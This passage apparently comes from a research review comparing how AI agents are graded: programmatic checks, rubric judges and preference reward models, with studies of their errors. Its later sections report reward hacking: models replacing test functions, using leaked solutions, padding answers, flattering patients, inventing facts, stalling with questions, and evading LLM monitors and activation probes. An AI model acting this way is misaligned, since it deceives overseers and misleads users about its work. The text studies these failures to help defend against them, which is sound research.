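Sodhi and colleagues at OpenAI applied ARGO to two reward models for chat responses. One was trained on the choices of people similar to ordinary ChatGPT users, the other on the choices of experts who knew OpenAI's policies well. In the first model's rubric, lists, code and other concrete products are "highly valued even if minor inaccuracies". That rubric also favors a confident tone and accepting the user's assumptions. The experts' rubric puts more weight on accuracy and on following instructions exactly. It also penalizes false claims to have done something, such as sending an email, which is a common fault in agents. The two groups also saw different questions and responses, so their preferences may explain only part of the difference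 between the rubrics.

ARGO's rubrics only approximate the reward model. For the ordinary users, they agreed with it on about 76% of pairs when ARGO learned from the reward model's verdicts, and about 64% when it learned directly from people's choices. Sodhi and colleagues think the first figure is higher because the reward model smooths out inconsistencies in what people chose. It is unclear whether deleting an unwanted criterion from the rubric and training an agent with the edited version would remove the corresponding habit.

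The researchers also examined a reward model for web pages. Its rubric gave the most weight to content, layout and typography, and less to whether the page worked. In one pair, the reward model preferred the better-looking page even though that page's buttons were broken. The human raters had compared the pages on appearance, so the mistake may come from the question they answered rather than from a failure to notice the broken buttons. Either way, training with this reward model would do little to teach an agent to make buttons work.

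### Learning from users' choices

A company with many users can collect verdicts without hiring raters. The code editor Cursor has a feature called Tab that suggests the programmer's next edit, and it handles over 400 million requests a day. Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain, in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, explain how they train it on which suggestions people accept. In a simplified version of their reward, an accepted suggestion earns 0.75, a rejected one −0.25, and no suggestion 0. If the chance of acceptance is p, the expected reward for making a suggestion is:

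```
0.75p − 0.25(1 − p) = p − 0.25
```

The model therefore does best by making a suggestion only when p is above 25%. The training method needs choices about the current model's suggestions, so Cursor releases a new version and collects data on it within two hours. The resulting model made 21% fewer suggestions than the previous one, and users accepted them at a 28% higher rate.

Accepting a suggestion differs from choosing between two attempts because the user sees only one suggestion, knows where it came from and may accept it before noticing a mistake. GitHub's *The road to better completions* describes another problem. GitHub originally optimized its Copilot assistant for the highest acceptance rate, then realized that this could favor large numbers of short, simple suggestions. It now also measures how many accepted characters stay in the code, and reports that its new model increased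 that figure by 20% and the acceptance rate by 12%.

Users' corrections contain more information than a yes or no. In *Echo*, Dong, Liang and colleagues (2026) trained a code-completion model on what programmers at Tencent Cloud eventually wrote. Their software records the code before and after the cursor, waits until the programmer has finished working there, and extracts the code that is now between those two parts. Another model trims this code to the length of a useful suggestion, and the completion model learns to produce the trimmed version. The acceptance rate for suggestions rose from 25.7% to 35.7%. Because the model learns from examples, this method needs neither scores nor a reward model.

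Two developers report using such feedback for agents that carry out whole tasks. *The Verification Horizon* describes training on signals extracted from users' comments and behavior. This improved results on five internal coding benchmarks, one of them by 13.3 percentage points. Jackson, Trapani and colleagues describe in *Improving Composer through real-time RL* how Cursor turns users' responses to its coding agent, Composer, into rewards and releases a new version as often as every five hours. In a live comparison between versions, the agent's edits stayed in the code 2.28% more often, and users sent 3.13% fewer dissatisfied replies.

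Part of Composer's reward depended on the edits it made. It learned to put off risky edits by asking the user questions, because it wasn't penalized for code it hadn't written. Cursor noticed that Composer was editing less and less, and changed the reward.

Most of Composer's tasks are short enough for users to respond within an hour. Jackson and colleagues expect feedback to become less frequent as agents work alone for longer, but clearer, because users will be judging a finished result instead of a single edit.

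## When the same work is graded in two ways, how far do the verdicts differ?

Most of the error rates given so far come from different agents, tasks and reference labels, so little can be learned about the methods by comparing them directly. A few studies avoid this problem by grading the same attempts in more than one way. When programmatic checks disagreed with people in these studies, the checks mostly rejected web task attempts that people considered successful and passed software changes that people would not have accepted.

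A disagreement between two graders doesn't show which one is wrong, and sometimes neither is. In the refund example, the payment check passes attempt A and the rubric marks it down, but both verdicts are correct because the two graders check different parts of the work.

### Rules, judges and experts on web tasks

For *AgentRewardBench*, Lù, Kazemnejad and colleagues (2025) collected 1,302 attempts by agents built on four models. The tasks came from five web benchmarks and ranged from shopping to updating records in ServiceNow, software that companies use to manage IT work. Six researchers who specialize in web agents reviewed the screenshots, actions and reasoning to decide whether each attempt had achieved its goal. A second expert relabeled one agent's attempts on one benchmark and agreed with the first on 89.3% of them.

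The researchers compared these labels with the verdicts of 12 model judges and of the benchmarks' own rules. The rules are programmatic checks that compare the agent's answer, or the page's content or URL, with expected values.

| Grader | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| Benchmarks' own rules | 83.8% | 55.9% |
| GPT-4o (the most precise judge) | 69.8% | 83.1% |
| Qwen2.5-VL (the judge with the highest recall) | 64.3% | 89.8% |
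| NNetNav (an earlier judge) | 52.5% | 82.4% |

For every 100 real successes, the rules passed 56, along with about 11 failures. The GPT-4o judge passed 83, along with about 36 failures.

The rules often failed good attempts over details that made no difference to the user. One agent, asked for the national park closest to Maine's largest city, replied with a full sentence naming Acadia National Park. The rule accepted only the park's name, so the attempt failed. The judges more often missed part of the instruction or accepted the agent's claims. In one case, a user asked an agent to buy the cheapest cereal with a cartoon character on the box. The agent only put the cereal in the cart, but the judge wrote that the agent had bought it.

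Checking by code can have high recall. On WorkArena, a set of basic ServiceNow tasks, the rules passed 91.9% of the successful runs and none of the failed ones. On WebArena, where many tasks ask for an answer in words, they passed only 53.8% of the successful runs.

The experts may also have been too generous in their labeling. When Rosset and colleagues re-examined 30 attempts that the experts had labeled successful, they judged 8 to be failures. If that held more widely, the rules would have missed fewer real successes than the table suggests, and the judges would have been even less precise. But the sample was small, and Rosset and colleagues applied their own guidelines, which are strict about side effects.

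The agents and judges date from early 2025 or before. Newer judges, such as the Universal Verifier, can pass far fewer bad attempts. The rules don't improve with newer models, so they will keep failing good attempts until somebody rewrites them.

### How grading errors can reverse a ranking

A grader that is too strict lowers every agent's score, but that alone doesn't change their order. Suppose an agent really succeeds on a share s of tasks, and the grader passes a share r of its good attempts and a share f of its bad ones. The benchmark then reports:

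```
reported success rate = r·s + f·(1 − s) = f + (r − f)·s
```

If r and f are the same for every agent, and r is larger than f, the better agent gets the higher score, apart from chance. The order can reverse only if the grader makes more errors on one agent's work than on another's.

Lù and colleagues found this kind of difference:

| Agent | Experts | GPT-4o judge | Rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 33.0% | 38.0% | 20.4% |
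| GPT-4o | 31.3% | 35.3% | 16.3% |
| Qwen2.5-VL | 22.3% | 31.7% | 19.5% |
| Llama 3.3 | 17.0% | 17.5% | 13.3% |

GPT-4o scored nine points higher than Qwen2.5-VL when experts did the grading, but three points lower when rules were used. GPT-4o's score was 15 points lower under the rules than under the experts, while Qwen2.5-VL's was less than three points lower. This is possibly because the agents phrased their answers differently, since a rule that requires an exact match penalizes an agent for answering in full sentences. Qwen2.5-VL's three-point lead is small enough to be chance, but chance is less likely to explain the difference in how far the two scores fell.

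The judge ranked the agents in the same order as the experts overall, but not on every benchmark. On WebArena, it gave Qwen2.5-VL a success rate of 52.6% and GPT-4o 50.0%, while the experts gave them 33.3% and 42.3%. A developer choosing between these two agents could have picked the wrong one with either method.

### Code and a judge that read the same log

Pham-Dinh, Ishmam and colleagues (2026) ran a similar comparison with newer models in *Back to Basics*. They built MiniWeb, a set of 65 linked imitation websites including a shop, a bank and a webmail service, and had ten open-weight agents attempt 369 tasks on it. Code graded each attempt by checking the log of requests that the agent's browser sent to the server. A judge model, Gemini 3.5 Flash, graded the attempt against a rubric, using the same log and the screenshots.

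The judge and the code gave the same verdict on 93.1% of 3,689 attempts (kappa 0.85). The judge alone passed 201 attempts, and the code alone passed 52.

To find out which grader was right, a person labeled 120 attempts at an earlier version of the tasks without seeing either verdict. The researchers chose a sample with many disagreements. The person agreed with the judge on 34 of the 36 attempts that only the judge had passed, and with the code on 19 of the 24 that only the code had passed. (The paper also reports agreement with the judge on 7 of those 24, so one of the two counts must be wrong.) When the graders disagreed, the one that passed the attempt was usually right and the other had wrongly failed it.

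The sample also included 30 attempts that both graders had marked as failures, and the person judged three of them successful. At that rate, both graders would have wrongly failed about 225 of the 2,256 attempts they both rejected, nearly as many as the 268 on which they disagreed. A sample of 30 gives only a very rough estimate, but it suggests that both graders can be wrong even when they agree.

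After weighting the sample to represent all the attempts, Pham-Dinh and colleagues estimate that the judge was right on 92.2% of attempts and the code on 88.9%. The margins of error overlap, so neither is clearly better. The audit also revealed eight tasks with a faulty check or an unnecessary requirement. In one of them, the check passed an agent for joining a meeting without the passcode.

The judge here was much less prone to false passes than those in *AgentRewardBench*. It is a newer model, but it also had better evidence, because it could read the server's log. If an agent claims to have applied a filter when it hasn't, the log will contain no request for one. Both graders used the log, which probably also helps explain why they agreed so often.

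### Code that passes its tests but isn't ready to use

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, ran a small study of software work, described in its *Research Update* (August 2025). An agent built on Claude 3.7 Sonnet attempted 18 tasks from two large open-source projects. The tasks had taken the projects' maintainers between 20 minutes and four hours each, with an average of 1.3 hours. The agent's code passed the original developers' tests, which the agent couldn't see, in 38% of attempts (give or take 19 percentage points).

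METR's staff then reviewed 15 attempts by hand, each at a different task, and concluded that the projects could not have merged any of them without further work. But 11 of the 15 had failed the tests too, so the two methods disagreed on only four attempts. The reviewers recorded five kinds of fault:

| Fault | Attempts that failed the tests (11) | Attempts that passed the tests (4) |
|---|---|---|
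| Main function missing or incorrect | 100% | 25% |
| Too few tests for the new code | 91% | 100% |
| Missing or poor documentation | 89% | 75% |
| Formatting or type errors | 73% | 75% |
| Other problems with code quality | 64% | 50% |

Apart from the first, the faults were about as common in code that passed as in code that failed. The percentages are rough because only four attempts passed, but they suggest that the test results gave almost no information about documentation or style. The reviewers estimated that the passing attempts would take an average of 26 minutes each to fix, about a third of the time a maintainer had taken to do the whole task.

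The reviewers were not maintainers of the two projects. Both projects also have strict standards, and METR notes that the same code might be good enough elsewhere.

### What the maintainers would accept

In March 2026, METR published a larger study based on SWE-bench Verified. Four maintainers from three of its projects (scikit-learn, Sphinx and pytest) reviewed 296 AI-written changes, covering 95 of the benchmark's 500 tasks. The changes came from agents built on five models, the oldest Claude 3.5 Sonnet and the newest Claude Sonnet 4.5. For the main analysis, METR sent the maintainers only changes that had passed the benchmark's tests and counted those that had failed as rejected.

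The maintainers reviewed each change on GitHub, as they would any contribution, and either accepted it or asked for revisions. METR didn't tell them which changes came from AI, though some may have guessed. The source can influence a reviewer's decision. In a survey described in *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026), reviewers were less willing to accept AI-written changes without further explanation than human-written ones, even when both had passed automated checks.

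To find out how strict the maintainers were, METR also gave them 47 human-written changes that the projects had already merged. The maintainers accepted 68% of these, so METR divided each model's acceptance rate by 0.68. A model with 34% of its changes accepted would therefore score 50%.

On average, maintainers' acceptance rates were 34.9 percentage points below test scores before this adjustment and 24.2 points below after it. These gaps imply an average test score of about 58% and an average acceptance rate of about 23% before the adjustment and 33% after it.

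The adjustment assumes that maintainers reject good AI-written changes as often as good human-written ones, which may not be true. They may have recognized some of the human-written changes, since their projects had already merged them. Human contributors also usually revise their work after feedback, while the agents had only one attempt. METR gives this as a reason not to read the result as a limit on what the agents can do, and expects that better prompting could fix many of the problems.

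The maintainers gave a main reason for each rejection: the change did not fix the problem or had bugs, it broke other code, or its quality was too low. The mix of reasons varied between models. Claude 3.7 Sonnet passed the tests more often than Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but maintainers also found more cases where its code passed without solving the problem. Claude Sonnet 4.5 improved on Claude Opus 4 mainly in code quality. GPT-5 was much weaker than the Claude models in code quality.

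The gap also varied by project. After adjustment, it was 18 points for scikit-learn, 23 for Sphinx and 43 for pytest. Only one maintainer reviewed the changes for Sphinx and one for pytest, so how strict each reviewer was may explain part of the difference.

In METR's study, maintainers reviewed 31 changes that had failed the tests, covering 27 tasks, and found that the tests had rejected valid work on only one task. OpenAI's audit of the same benchmark found far more such errors, but it covered only tasks that a model had often failed, and METR's sample was small and not random.

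The choice of grader greatly affects estimates of what agents can do. METR often summarizes a model's ability by the length of task, in human working time, at which it succeeds half the time. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, that length was about 50 minutes when graded by the tests and 8 minutes when graded by the maintainers. Both figures are rough because the benchmark's tasks don't vary much in length.

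The study includes no model newer than Claude Sonnet 4.5, so the gap may have changed since. METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) describes new data suggesting that recent models speed up software developers, whereas models from early 2025 had slowed experienced developers down. These data would be consistent with a smaller gap but don't measure it.

### Rubrics written after exploring the code

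A maintainer can judge a change partly because they know the rest of the project. Raghavendra, Gunjal and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Rubrics as Contextual Verifiers for SWE Agents*, tried to give a rubric some of that knowledge. At Scale AI, they had an agent built on Claude Sonnet 4.5 explore a project's code before writing criteria for a particular problem. The criteria cover four subjects:

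- whether the patch (the proposed change) edits the right places and nothing else
- whether it meets the requirements in the problem description
- whether it avoids shortcuts such as weakening the tests
- whether the code should run correctly.

Each criterion has a weight from 1 to 3. GPT-5 then reads the patch and decides which criteria it meets, without running any code.

Exploring the project makes the criteria more specific. For one problem, a rubric written from the description alone required a change to the file that generates the HTML. The rubric written after exploring the code specified the class to change, `KeyboardTransform`, and its file.

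Raghavendra and colleagues tested the rubrics by using them to choose among patches. Two models each wrote 16 patches for every task in SWE-bench Verified, and each method picked the one it scored highest. The table shows how often the chosen patch passed the benchmark's hidden tests.

| How the patch was chosen | Patches by Qwen3-32B | Patches by Qwen3-Coder-30B-A3B |
|---|---|---|
| At random | 22.6% | 39.6% |
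| Most similar to the other patches | 33.2% | 47.6% |
| Tests written by an agent | 33.6% | 49.0% |
| Most similar to an agent's own patch | 35.0% | 49.6% |
| A model's direct estimate that the patch is correct | 37.1% | 50.2% |
| Rubric written after exploring the code | 40.6% | 54.2% |
| Perfect choice | 51.4% | 65.6% |

Rubrics led the next-best method by 3.5 points for one model and 4.0 for the other. Each score has a standard error of about two points, so chance may account for part of the lead, though the lead was similar for both models. Rubrics that Claude wrote without access to the code did worse, by 4.0 points on Qwen3-32B's patches and 1.4 on Qwen3-Coder's.

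The rubrics beat agent-written tests, which had to run properly as well as tell good patches from bad ones. The experiment couldn't show whether rubrics are better than the developers' hidden tests, because those tests decided which choices were right. A rubric that rejected a patch for a real fault those tests had missed would have lost credit.

Raghavendra and colleagues compared rubric scores with hidden-test results and report an area under the ROC curve of 0.886. This is the probability that a randomly chosen patch that passes the tests gets a higher rubric score than a randomly chosen patch that fails them, counting a tie as half. Patches that passed typically scored between 0.85 and 1, and those that failed often scored around 0.4 to 0.5. They don't report how often the rubrics and the tests gave the same verdict.

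Correct work also lost points on the rubrics. The original developers' fixes all pass the tests, but they scored an average of only 0.82 on Claude Sonnet 4.5's rubrics. One recurring reason was that the criteria were too specific about where to make the change.

The researchers examined the disagreements on 100 tasks, looking at patches that passed the tests but scored below 0.7 on the rubric. GPT-5 classified 54% of the failed criteria as useful, most often because the patch had missed the underlying cause or an unusual case. It classified the other 46% as unhelpful, for example because they required one particular fix. In a post for Scale AI's website, *Agentic Rubrics* (2026), the researchers write that rubrics are "often right" when they disagree with the tests. That split is weak support for the claim, especially as GPT-5 had also applied the rubrics.

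Some of the faults were real, though. In the plotting library Matplotlib, saving a figure with a small chart inset in a larger one could cause a crash. One patch prevented the crash by giving the inset a size of zero whenever the error occurred. The patch passed the tests, but Matplotlib then ignored the inset when laying out the saved figure. The rubric required the inset to keep its size and position. It also required the patch to set a particular variable before a particular function call, so it could fail a correct fix that worked differently.

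### Errors, and differences in what is measured

In the web studies, every grader judged whether the agent had done what the user asked. If one grader passed an attempt and another failed it, either at least one was wrong or the instruction was ambiguous. The programmatic checks erred mostly by failing successful attempts, because the people who wrote them had not foreseen every acceptable answer.

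In METR's second study, the tests checked whether the code behaved as expected, while the maintainers decided whether they wanted it in their project. If a maintainer found that the code didn't solve the problem, the tests had wrongly passed it. But if a maintainer rejected working code because it was hard to read, the tests hadn't made an error, since they weren't written to measure readability. METR's gap of 24 points includes both kinds of rejection, so it overstates how often the tests wrongly passed code.

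If a check rejects "14 March" because it expects "March 14", the developer should fix the check. If working code lacks documentation, the developer should first decide whether the task requires it, then state the decision in the agent's instructions.

Human reviewers can also pass work that fails when measured. *Merged, Not Measured* (2026) examined changes that coding agents had made to try to speed up software. Of 30 changes that maintainers had merged, 18 delivered the improvement by the researchers' criterion, while 9 made no significant difference or made the software slower. For 17 of the 28 that came with tests, the tests also passed on the original code, so passing them was no evidence that the change had worked.

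Long attempts are especially hard for people to grade. *AgentLens* (2026), an evaluation of coding agents, describes human review of full trajectories as exhausting and error-prone. In informal trials with pairwise comparisons, its developers had the impression that a model judge agreed with people at least as well as people agreed with one another, but they give no figures. GDPval's automatic grader agreed with people slightly less than people agreed with one another. None of these studies graded the same agents' work in all three ways, with a programmatic check, a rubric and pairwise preference.

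## Which method is hardest to game when an agent is trained on it?

A programmatic check is probably the hardest to game, as long as the agent can't reach the check or the answers and the check covers everything the task requires. Rubrics and reward models can be gamed in more ways, because nobody can list in advance every way to mislead a judge or a reward model. This ranking is tentative because it comes from separate experiments with different models and tasks. No study appears to have trained the same agent against all three methods under equal optimization pressure.

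### Why an accurate verifier can fail

A verifier's error rate holds only for the kind of attempts it was measured on, and training changes the attempts. Suppose a judge for the refund task wrongly accepts vague messages that say the money will arrive "soon" instead of giving the date. If one message in 100 is vague, the judge is wrong 1% of the time. But a vague message earns full marks and is easier to write than a correct one, so training makes vague messages more common. Once half the messages are vague, the same judge is wrong half the time.

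Egashira and colleagues saw this happen in their arithmetic experiments. One of their faulty verifiers accepted any answer within a certain margin of the right one. By about step 50 of training, it was accepting nearly all wrong answers, and the model stopped improving. They then narrowed the fault so that the verifier accepted wrong answers only if they were too high, or only if they were too low. This verifier made fewer errors at the start but did more harm, apparently because it pushed the model to overestimate or underestimate.

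The harm also depended on whether the behavior that fooled the verifier usually came with right or wrong answers. If the model already behaved that way often and was usually wrong when it did, training could collapse. If it was usually right, training tended to level off too early. Rare behaviors that came with wrong answers tended to disappear.

*Chasing the Tail* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) uses a mathematical model of training to show that errors in scoring the best responses matter most. Each response gets a score u between 0 and 1, and training multiplies its probability by a factor proportional to e^(u/β), where a smaller β lets the model move further from its starting point. With β = 0.1, the factor for a response scoring 1 is about 148 times the factor for one scoring 0.5. In the paper's simulations, a reward that ranked only the best 10% of responses correctly soon worked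 almost as well as a perfect one. A reward that reversed the order of the best responses made quality collapse as training went further.

### Programmatic checks: loopholes and leaked answers

An agent can game a programmatic check by satisfying the test without doing the task, or by gaining access to the test or the answers. *Maco-RL* (2026) describes a training run in which the agent found leaked solutions in its environment, for example in leftover copies of the source code. It used them in 12.33% of its attempts at one set of coding tasks, but in 42.84% of the attempts that earned a reward. The developers removed the leaks they had identified and protected the test files.

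*Scalable Weak-to-Strong Verifier Hardening for Agent Environments* (2026) reports that many tasks across five benchmarks for command-line agents had checks that an agent could exploit, even when it couldn't read the checks' code.

In *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL*, Wong, Engels and Nanda (2026) deliberately left a loophole open so they could study remedies. They trained a small model, Qwen3-4B, on programming problems where its code could replace the function that ran the tests. Nobody told the model to cheat, but it learned to do so in all ten runs on the standard problems.

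The researchers then added a monitor, an additional grader that lowers the reward when it detects cheating. One monitor was a language model that read the code. Another was a probe, a small classifier that reads the agent's internal activity. With either one, most runs still ended in cheating. When the monitor was a language model, the agent added more explanations that made its cheating code look innocent. With the probe, the agent first cheated in ways the probe already missed, and later its internal activity shifted so that the probe no longer recognized the cheating.

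The researchers simulated monitors with purely random errors by flipping some of the true labels, which left no pattern for the agent to learn. These simulated monitors, with 70% and 90% accuracy, matched or beat real monitors that were at least as accurate before training.

A short calculation shows why a 90% accurate monitor can be enough if its errors are random. Code that runs earns 0.5, passing the tests earns another 3, and an attempt that the monitor flags loses 3. At the point where cheating usually took off, the model was solving about 35% of problems honestly. The average rewards were therefore:

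```
cheating:         0.5 + 3        − 0.9 × 3 = 0.80
honest attempt:   0.5 + 0.35 × 3 − 0.1 × 3 = 1.25
```

Honest work earns more reward here, but if the model could solve fewer than 20% of the problems, cheating would earn more despite the monitor. Easier problems also reduced cheating without a monitor. When Wong and colleagues mixed in enough of them to raise the starting success rate from 20% to 49%, only 60% of runs ended in cheating.

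More capable monitors also helped. Four language models were about equally accurate as monitors before training, but the stronger ones lost less accuracy as training went on. The trained model solved 19.4% of test problems honestly when GLM 5.1 was the monitor, compared with 12.7% when the weaker Qwen3 235B was. When the monitor was a probe, discarding flagged attempts prevented the shift in internal activity that penalizing them had caused, though some runs still cheated in ways the probe had never been able to detect.

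In two other environments, the researchers combined a stronger judge, a lower flagging threshold and easier tasks. In a medical chat, the model had learned to agree with patients' wrong guesses about their diagnosis. The improved monitor brought this down to the rate seen in training without the loophole, without reducing accuracy. In biography writing, the model had learned to invent facts because the reward favored detail. The improved monitor stopped this too, while an improved probe reduced the inventions by only nine percentage points. Wong and colleagues still advise developers not to treat monitoring as a substitute for designing the environment carefully.

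### Rubrics: the judge's mistakes and the rubric's omissions

A model trained with a rubric can exploit the judge's mistakes or gaps in the rubric. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues at Scale AI measured the two separately. They trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small open model, to answer medical and scientific questions. The reward came from either GPT-4o-mini, a cheap and fairly weak judge, or the stronger GPT-OSS-120B.

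A panel of three leading models (GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6) graded the same responses with the same rubrics, but their grades did not affect training. Every 25 steps, the researchers took the criteria that the training judge had newly marked as met and calculated the weighted share that all three panel models rejected.

| | GPT-4o-mini as judge | GPT-OSS-120B as judge |
|---|---|---|
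| Agreement with the panel before training, medicine | 82.9% | 92.1% |
| Agreement with the panel before training, science | 75.8% | 92.1% |
| New credits the whole panel rejected, medicine | 39%, rising to 65% | 15–21%, no upward trend |
| New credits the whole panel rejected, science | 63%, rising to 75% | 19–28%, no upward trend |
| Loss of overall quality when judged without the rubric, medicine (7-point scale) | 2.26 | 0.95 |
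| Loss of overall quality when judged without the rubric, science (7-point scale) | 1.65 | 0.31 |

With the weak judge, the training score kept rising while the panel's score leveled off. The medical model's HealthBench result peaked at step 200 and had lost a quarter of its gain by step 450. With the strong judge, the training score and the panel's score stayed close, and the HealthBench result was still improving at the end.

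The two judges made the same kinds of mistakes, but the weak one made about seven times as many. They gave credit when a response met only part of a criterion, when it merely implied the required point, or when it made a related point instead. Each kind made up about a third of the 53,447 cases, and the proportions hardly changed during training.

A better judge can't correct for what the rubric omits. The panel of three models compared the original medical model with the version trained using the strong judge. When the panel used the rubrics, it preferred the trained version on 85.8% of questions. When it judged overall quality without the rubrics, it preferred the original on 78.4%. Training had made the responses more complete, but also much wordier, less relevant and less accurate.

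The likely reason is that about 90% of the rubrics' weight was for things a response should contain and less than 9% was for things it should avoid. In the refund task, if a rubric only lists what the message must say, a message that includes all of it but also invents a returns policy would get full marks. Mahmoud and colleagues did not test this explanation by changing the weights. They also ran each setup only once, and the verdicts without rubrics came from models, which may have their own biases.

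In *Rubric Dropout*, Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026) found a similar split on questions from outside the training set. GPT-4o-mini supplied the reward, and the stronger Claude Sonnet 4.6 graded the model's progress every 20 steps. On the hardest HealthBench questions, Sonnet's score peaked at 31.2% around step 240 and then declined, while GPT-4o-mini's score climbed to 72%. If GPT-4o-mini had only been too generous by a constant amount, the two scores would have risen and fallen together.

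Gaming a rubric is harder to spot than tampering with a test. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) lists flattery, self-praise and padding among the forms of rubric gaming.

Most of this evidence comes from models that answer questions, so it may not carry over fully to agents. *Maco-RL* reports one case from agent training, in which a judge model penalized invalid tool calls too lightly. This contributed to repeated collapses of the reward on one group of tasks. The developers strengthened the execution checks, shortened the attempts, and gave zero to any attempt with a malformed call. Training remained stable for the next 100 steps.

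### Preferences: what looks good to the reward model

Because a reward model becomes less reliable as the agent's work moves away from its training examples, training against it for too long can make the agent worse, which is known as over-optimization. Gao, Schulman and Hilton measured the effect in 2023, using a fixed reward model in place of human raters, as *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) recounts. The true reward, as given by this stand-in, rose at first and then fell. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026) gives a simple form of the curve:

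```
true reward = a + b × √D − c × D
```

D measures how far the trained model has moved from its starting point, and a, b and c are constants. Early training helps because the square root grows quickly at first. Once √D exceeds b / (2c), more training makes the model worse. Performance also rises and then falls under direct preference optimization, which trains a model on people's choices without a separate reward model.

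*Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties* (Baldo, Farinhas and colleagues, 2026) reports training against two reward models built from human preferences. One had learned from clinical psychologists' choices between counseling replies, and the other from readers' choices between stories. In both cases the reward kept rising through 200 training steps, but scores on outside benchmarks eventually fell. The model trained for counseling peaked at 3.69 and ended at 3.37, and the one trained for stories fell from 58.9 to 54.8.

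By the end of training, about 60% of the counseling replies began with "Okay", and almost every story contained the word "galactic", whatever the prompt. A single reply that begins with "Okay" is harmless, and the repetition is noticeable only across many responses, so a person comparing two replies has little reason to reject one for it.

### Experiments that compare methods directly

The best evidence that programmatic checks are harder to game than language-model judges comes from mathematics. Egashira and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Huang and colleagues in which verifiers built on language models graded a fixed set of answers more accurately than rule-based ones. But the language-model verifiers were easier to hack, and training with them led to worse results. Mathematical answers are short and easy to specify, so rule-based checks may have a smaller advantage in office work.

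Zhang, Wang and colleagues compared rubrics with reward models in medicine. They started with a rubric that GPT-4.1 had drafted from the question alone. GPT-4.1 then compared strong responses from other models and added criteria to tell them apart. For one question about a dangerous blood clot, two responses each had 18 of 20 points until GPT-4.1 added a criterion requiring urgent imaging, which only one recommended.

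| Source of the reward | Wins against Qwen3-8B | HealthBench |
|---|---|---|
| Reward model, trained on the model's own responses | 26.8% | 0.304 |
| Reward model, trained also on a stronger model's responses | 30.7% | 0.303 |
| Rubric drafted from the question alone | 21.7% | 0.300 |
| Rubric refined with four pairs of excellent, varied responses | 34.4% | 0.351 |

The refined rubric did best, but its first draft was no better than a reward model. In longer runs, models trained with the first draft began to get worse after about 60 steps, and those trained with the refined rubric after about 160. The researchers didn't report whether or when models trained with the reward models got worse, so the experiment doesn't show which method can be used longer before that happens. The preferences came from GPT-4.1, not from people, and GPT-4.1 also judged the wins.

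*Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* (Arunkumar, Gandhudi and colleagues, 2026) reports the experiment that comes closest to putting graders under equal training pressure. A small model had to explain why an access-control policy had allowed or blocked a request. A program could work out exactly which facts had determined the decision, so the researchers always knew the true quality of an explanation. They trained the same model for 150 steps against an exact verifier and seven kinds of faulty ones. Its true score before training was 0.731.

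| What the verifier rewarded | Score it reported at the end | True score at the end |
|---|---|---|
| Exactly the right reasons | same as the true score | 0.871 |
| The right decision, whatever the reasons | 1.000 | 0.714 |
| Enough reasons to settle the decision, with no penalty for extra ones | 0.940 | 0.667 |
| As many of the right reasons as possible, with no penalty for extra ones | 0.974 | 0.692 |

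When extra reasons carried no penalty, the model padded its explanations. One explanation listed eight facts when only three mattered. The verifier that checked only the decision resembles a programmatic check that looks only at the outcome. Its main fault was that it soon passed every attempt, so the model learned nothing from 137 of the 150 training steps.

A language-model judge did no measurable harm, but it only identified the facts that an explanation cited, and code then calculated the score. The result is therefore weak evidence about judges that apply a whole rubric. Arunkumar and colleagues did not test human preferences or a reward model. In repeated runs, verifiers that were too generous usually did harm, but the amount varied.

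### How the conditions of training matter

Whether a loophole leads to reward hacking depends on how the rest of the training goes. Prime Intellect's *Systematic Reward Hacking and Prime Sprints*, published in May 2026, argues that developers should therefore treat hacking as a problem of training dynamics as well as specification. The company, which hosts training runs, had a one-billion-parameter model write short texts under rules such as using no commas. The reward also included a hidden bonus for the word "silver", which the instructions never mentioned.

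The official task affected how quickly the word spread. When a text had to pass every check to score, the model almost never succeeded, and "silver" appeared in half of its texts after 38 steps. When only the easiest check counted, the model scored perfectly from the start, and the word took 47 steps to become that common. It took 77 steps when the score averaged seven checks, which the model could gradually improve. Prime Intellect's explanation is that each training step carries little information, so the hidden reward has the most influence when the official one does not distinguish between attempts.

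Adding a rule can therefore backfire. When the company banned the letter "v", which "silver" contains, the task became harder and the model adopted the word more readily. A hack can also grow from a very rare behavior. In another test, the word "Tuesday" appeared in 0.16% of stories about an ancient forest before training and in 47.7% after 100 steps of rewarding it. Egashira and colleagues found that rare habits disappeared if they occurred alongside wrong answers, but using "Tuesday" did not compete with any other requirement in its test.

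These models were very small, and their artificial reward triggered every time, though the results agree with Wong and colleagues' finding about easier problems. The specification still matters, because without the hidden reward, training would not have reinforced writing "silver".

How easily an agent learns to game a grading method also depends on the model and the loophole. In EleutherAI's *Investigating reward hacking*, researchers tried to get Qwen 3 models to learn 26 kinds of exploit on about 750 coding problems. The models learned them very slowly, if at all, unless the instructions asked them to look for exploits. After fine-tuning on examples of some exploits, GPT-OSS 20B used new ones in about 25% of cases without being asked, compared with less than 5% for Qwen 3 32B. EleutherAI suspects that model families differ. But the model that cheated in all of Wong and colleagues' unmonitored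 runs was also a Qwen 3 model, so how easy the loophole is to find probably matters as well.

### Remedies during training

Isolating the verifier keeps the agent from tampering with the test or copying the answers, but it doesn't improve a test that checks too little. The isolation may also have to cover systems outside the task. Wong and colleagues note that reward hacking is one suggested explanation for a 2026 incident in which OpenAI agents in a cybersecurity evaluation broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. *Scalable Weak-to-Strong Verifier Hardening for Agent Environments* warns that changing a check to block an exploit can also make it reject valid solutions.

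A held-out grader, which has no influence on the reward, can show when the training score stops reflecting real progress, so the developer can stop training there. Yang and colleagues ran theirs only at intervals because it cost 20 times as much as the training judge. Mahmoud and colleagues found a signal that doesn't require a judge. They had the model write responses with the rubric in view, then compared how likely it was to write those responses with and without the rubric. As the model learned to follow the rubric, the two probabilities got closer. This measure closely followed the panel's score, and the two peaked within 100 steps of each other.

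A held-out judge may share the training judge's weaknesses. In some of Wong and colleagues' runs, the training judge's accuracy dropped by 43%. The accuracy of three other judges on the same responses dropped by 30–34%, although the model had never trained against them.

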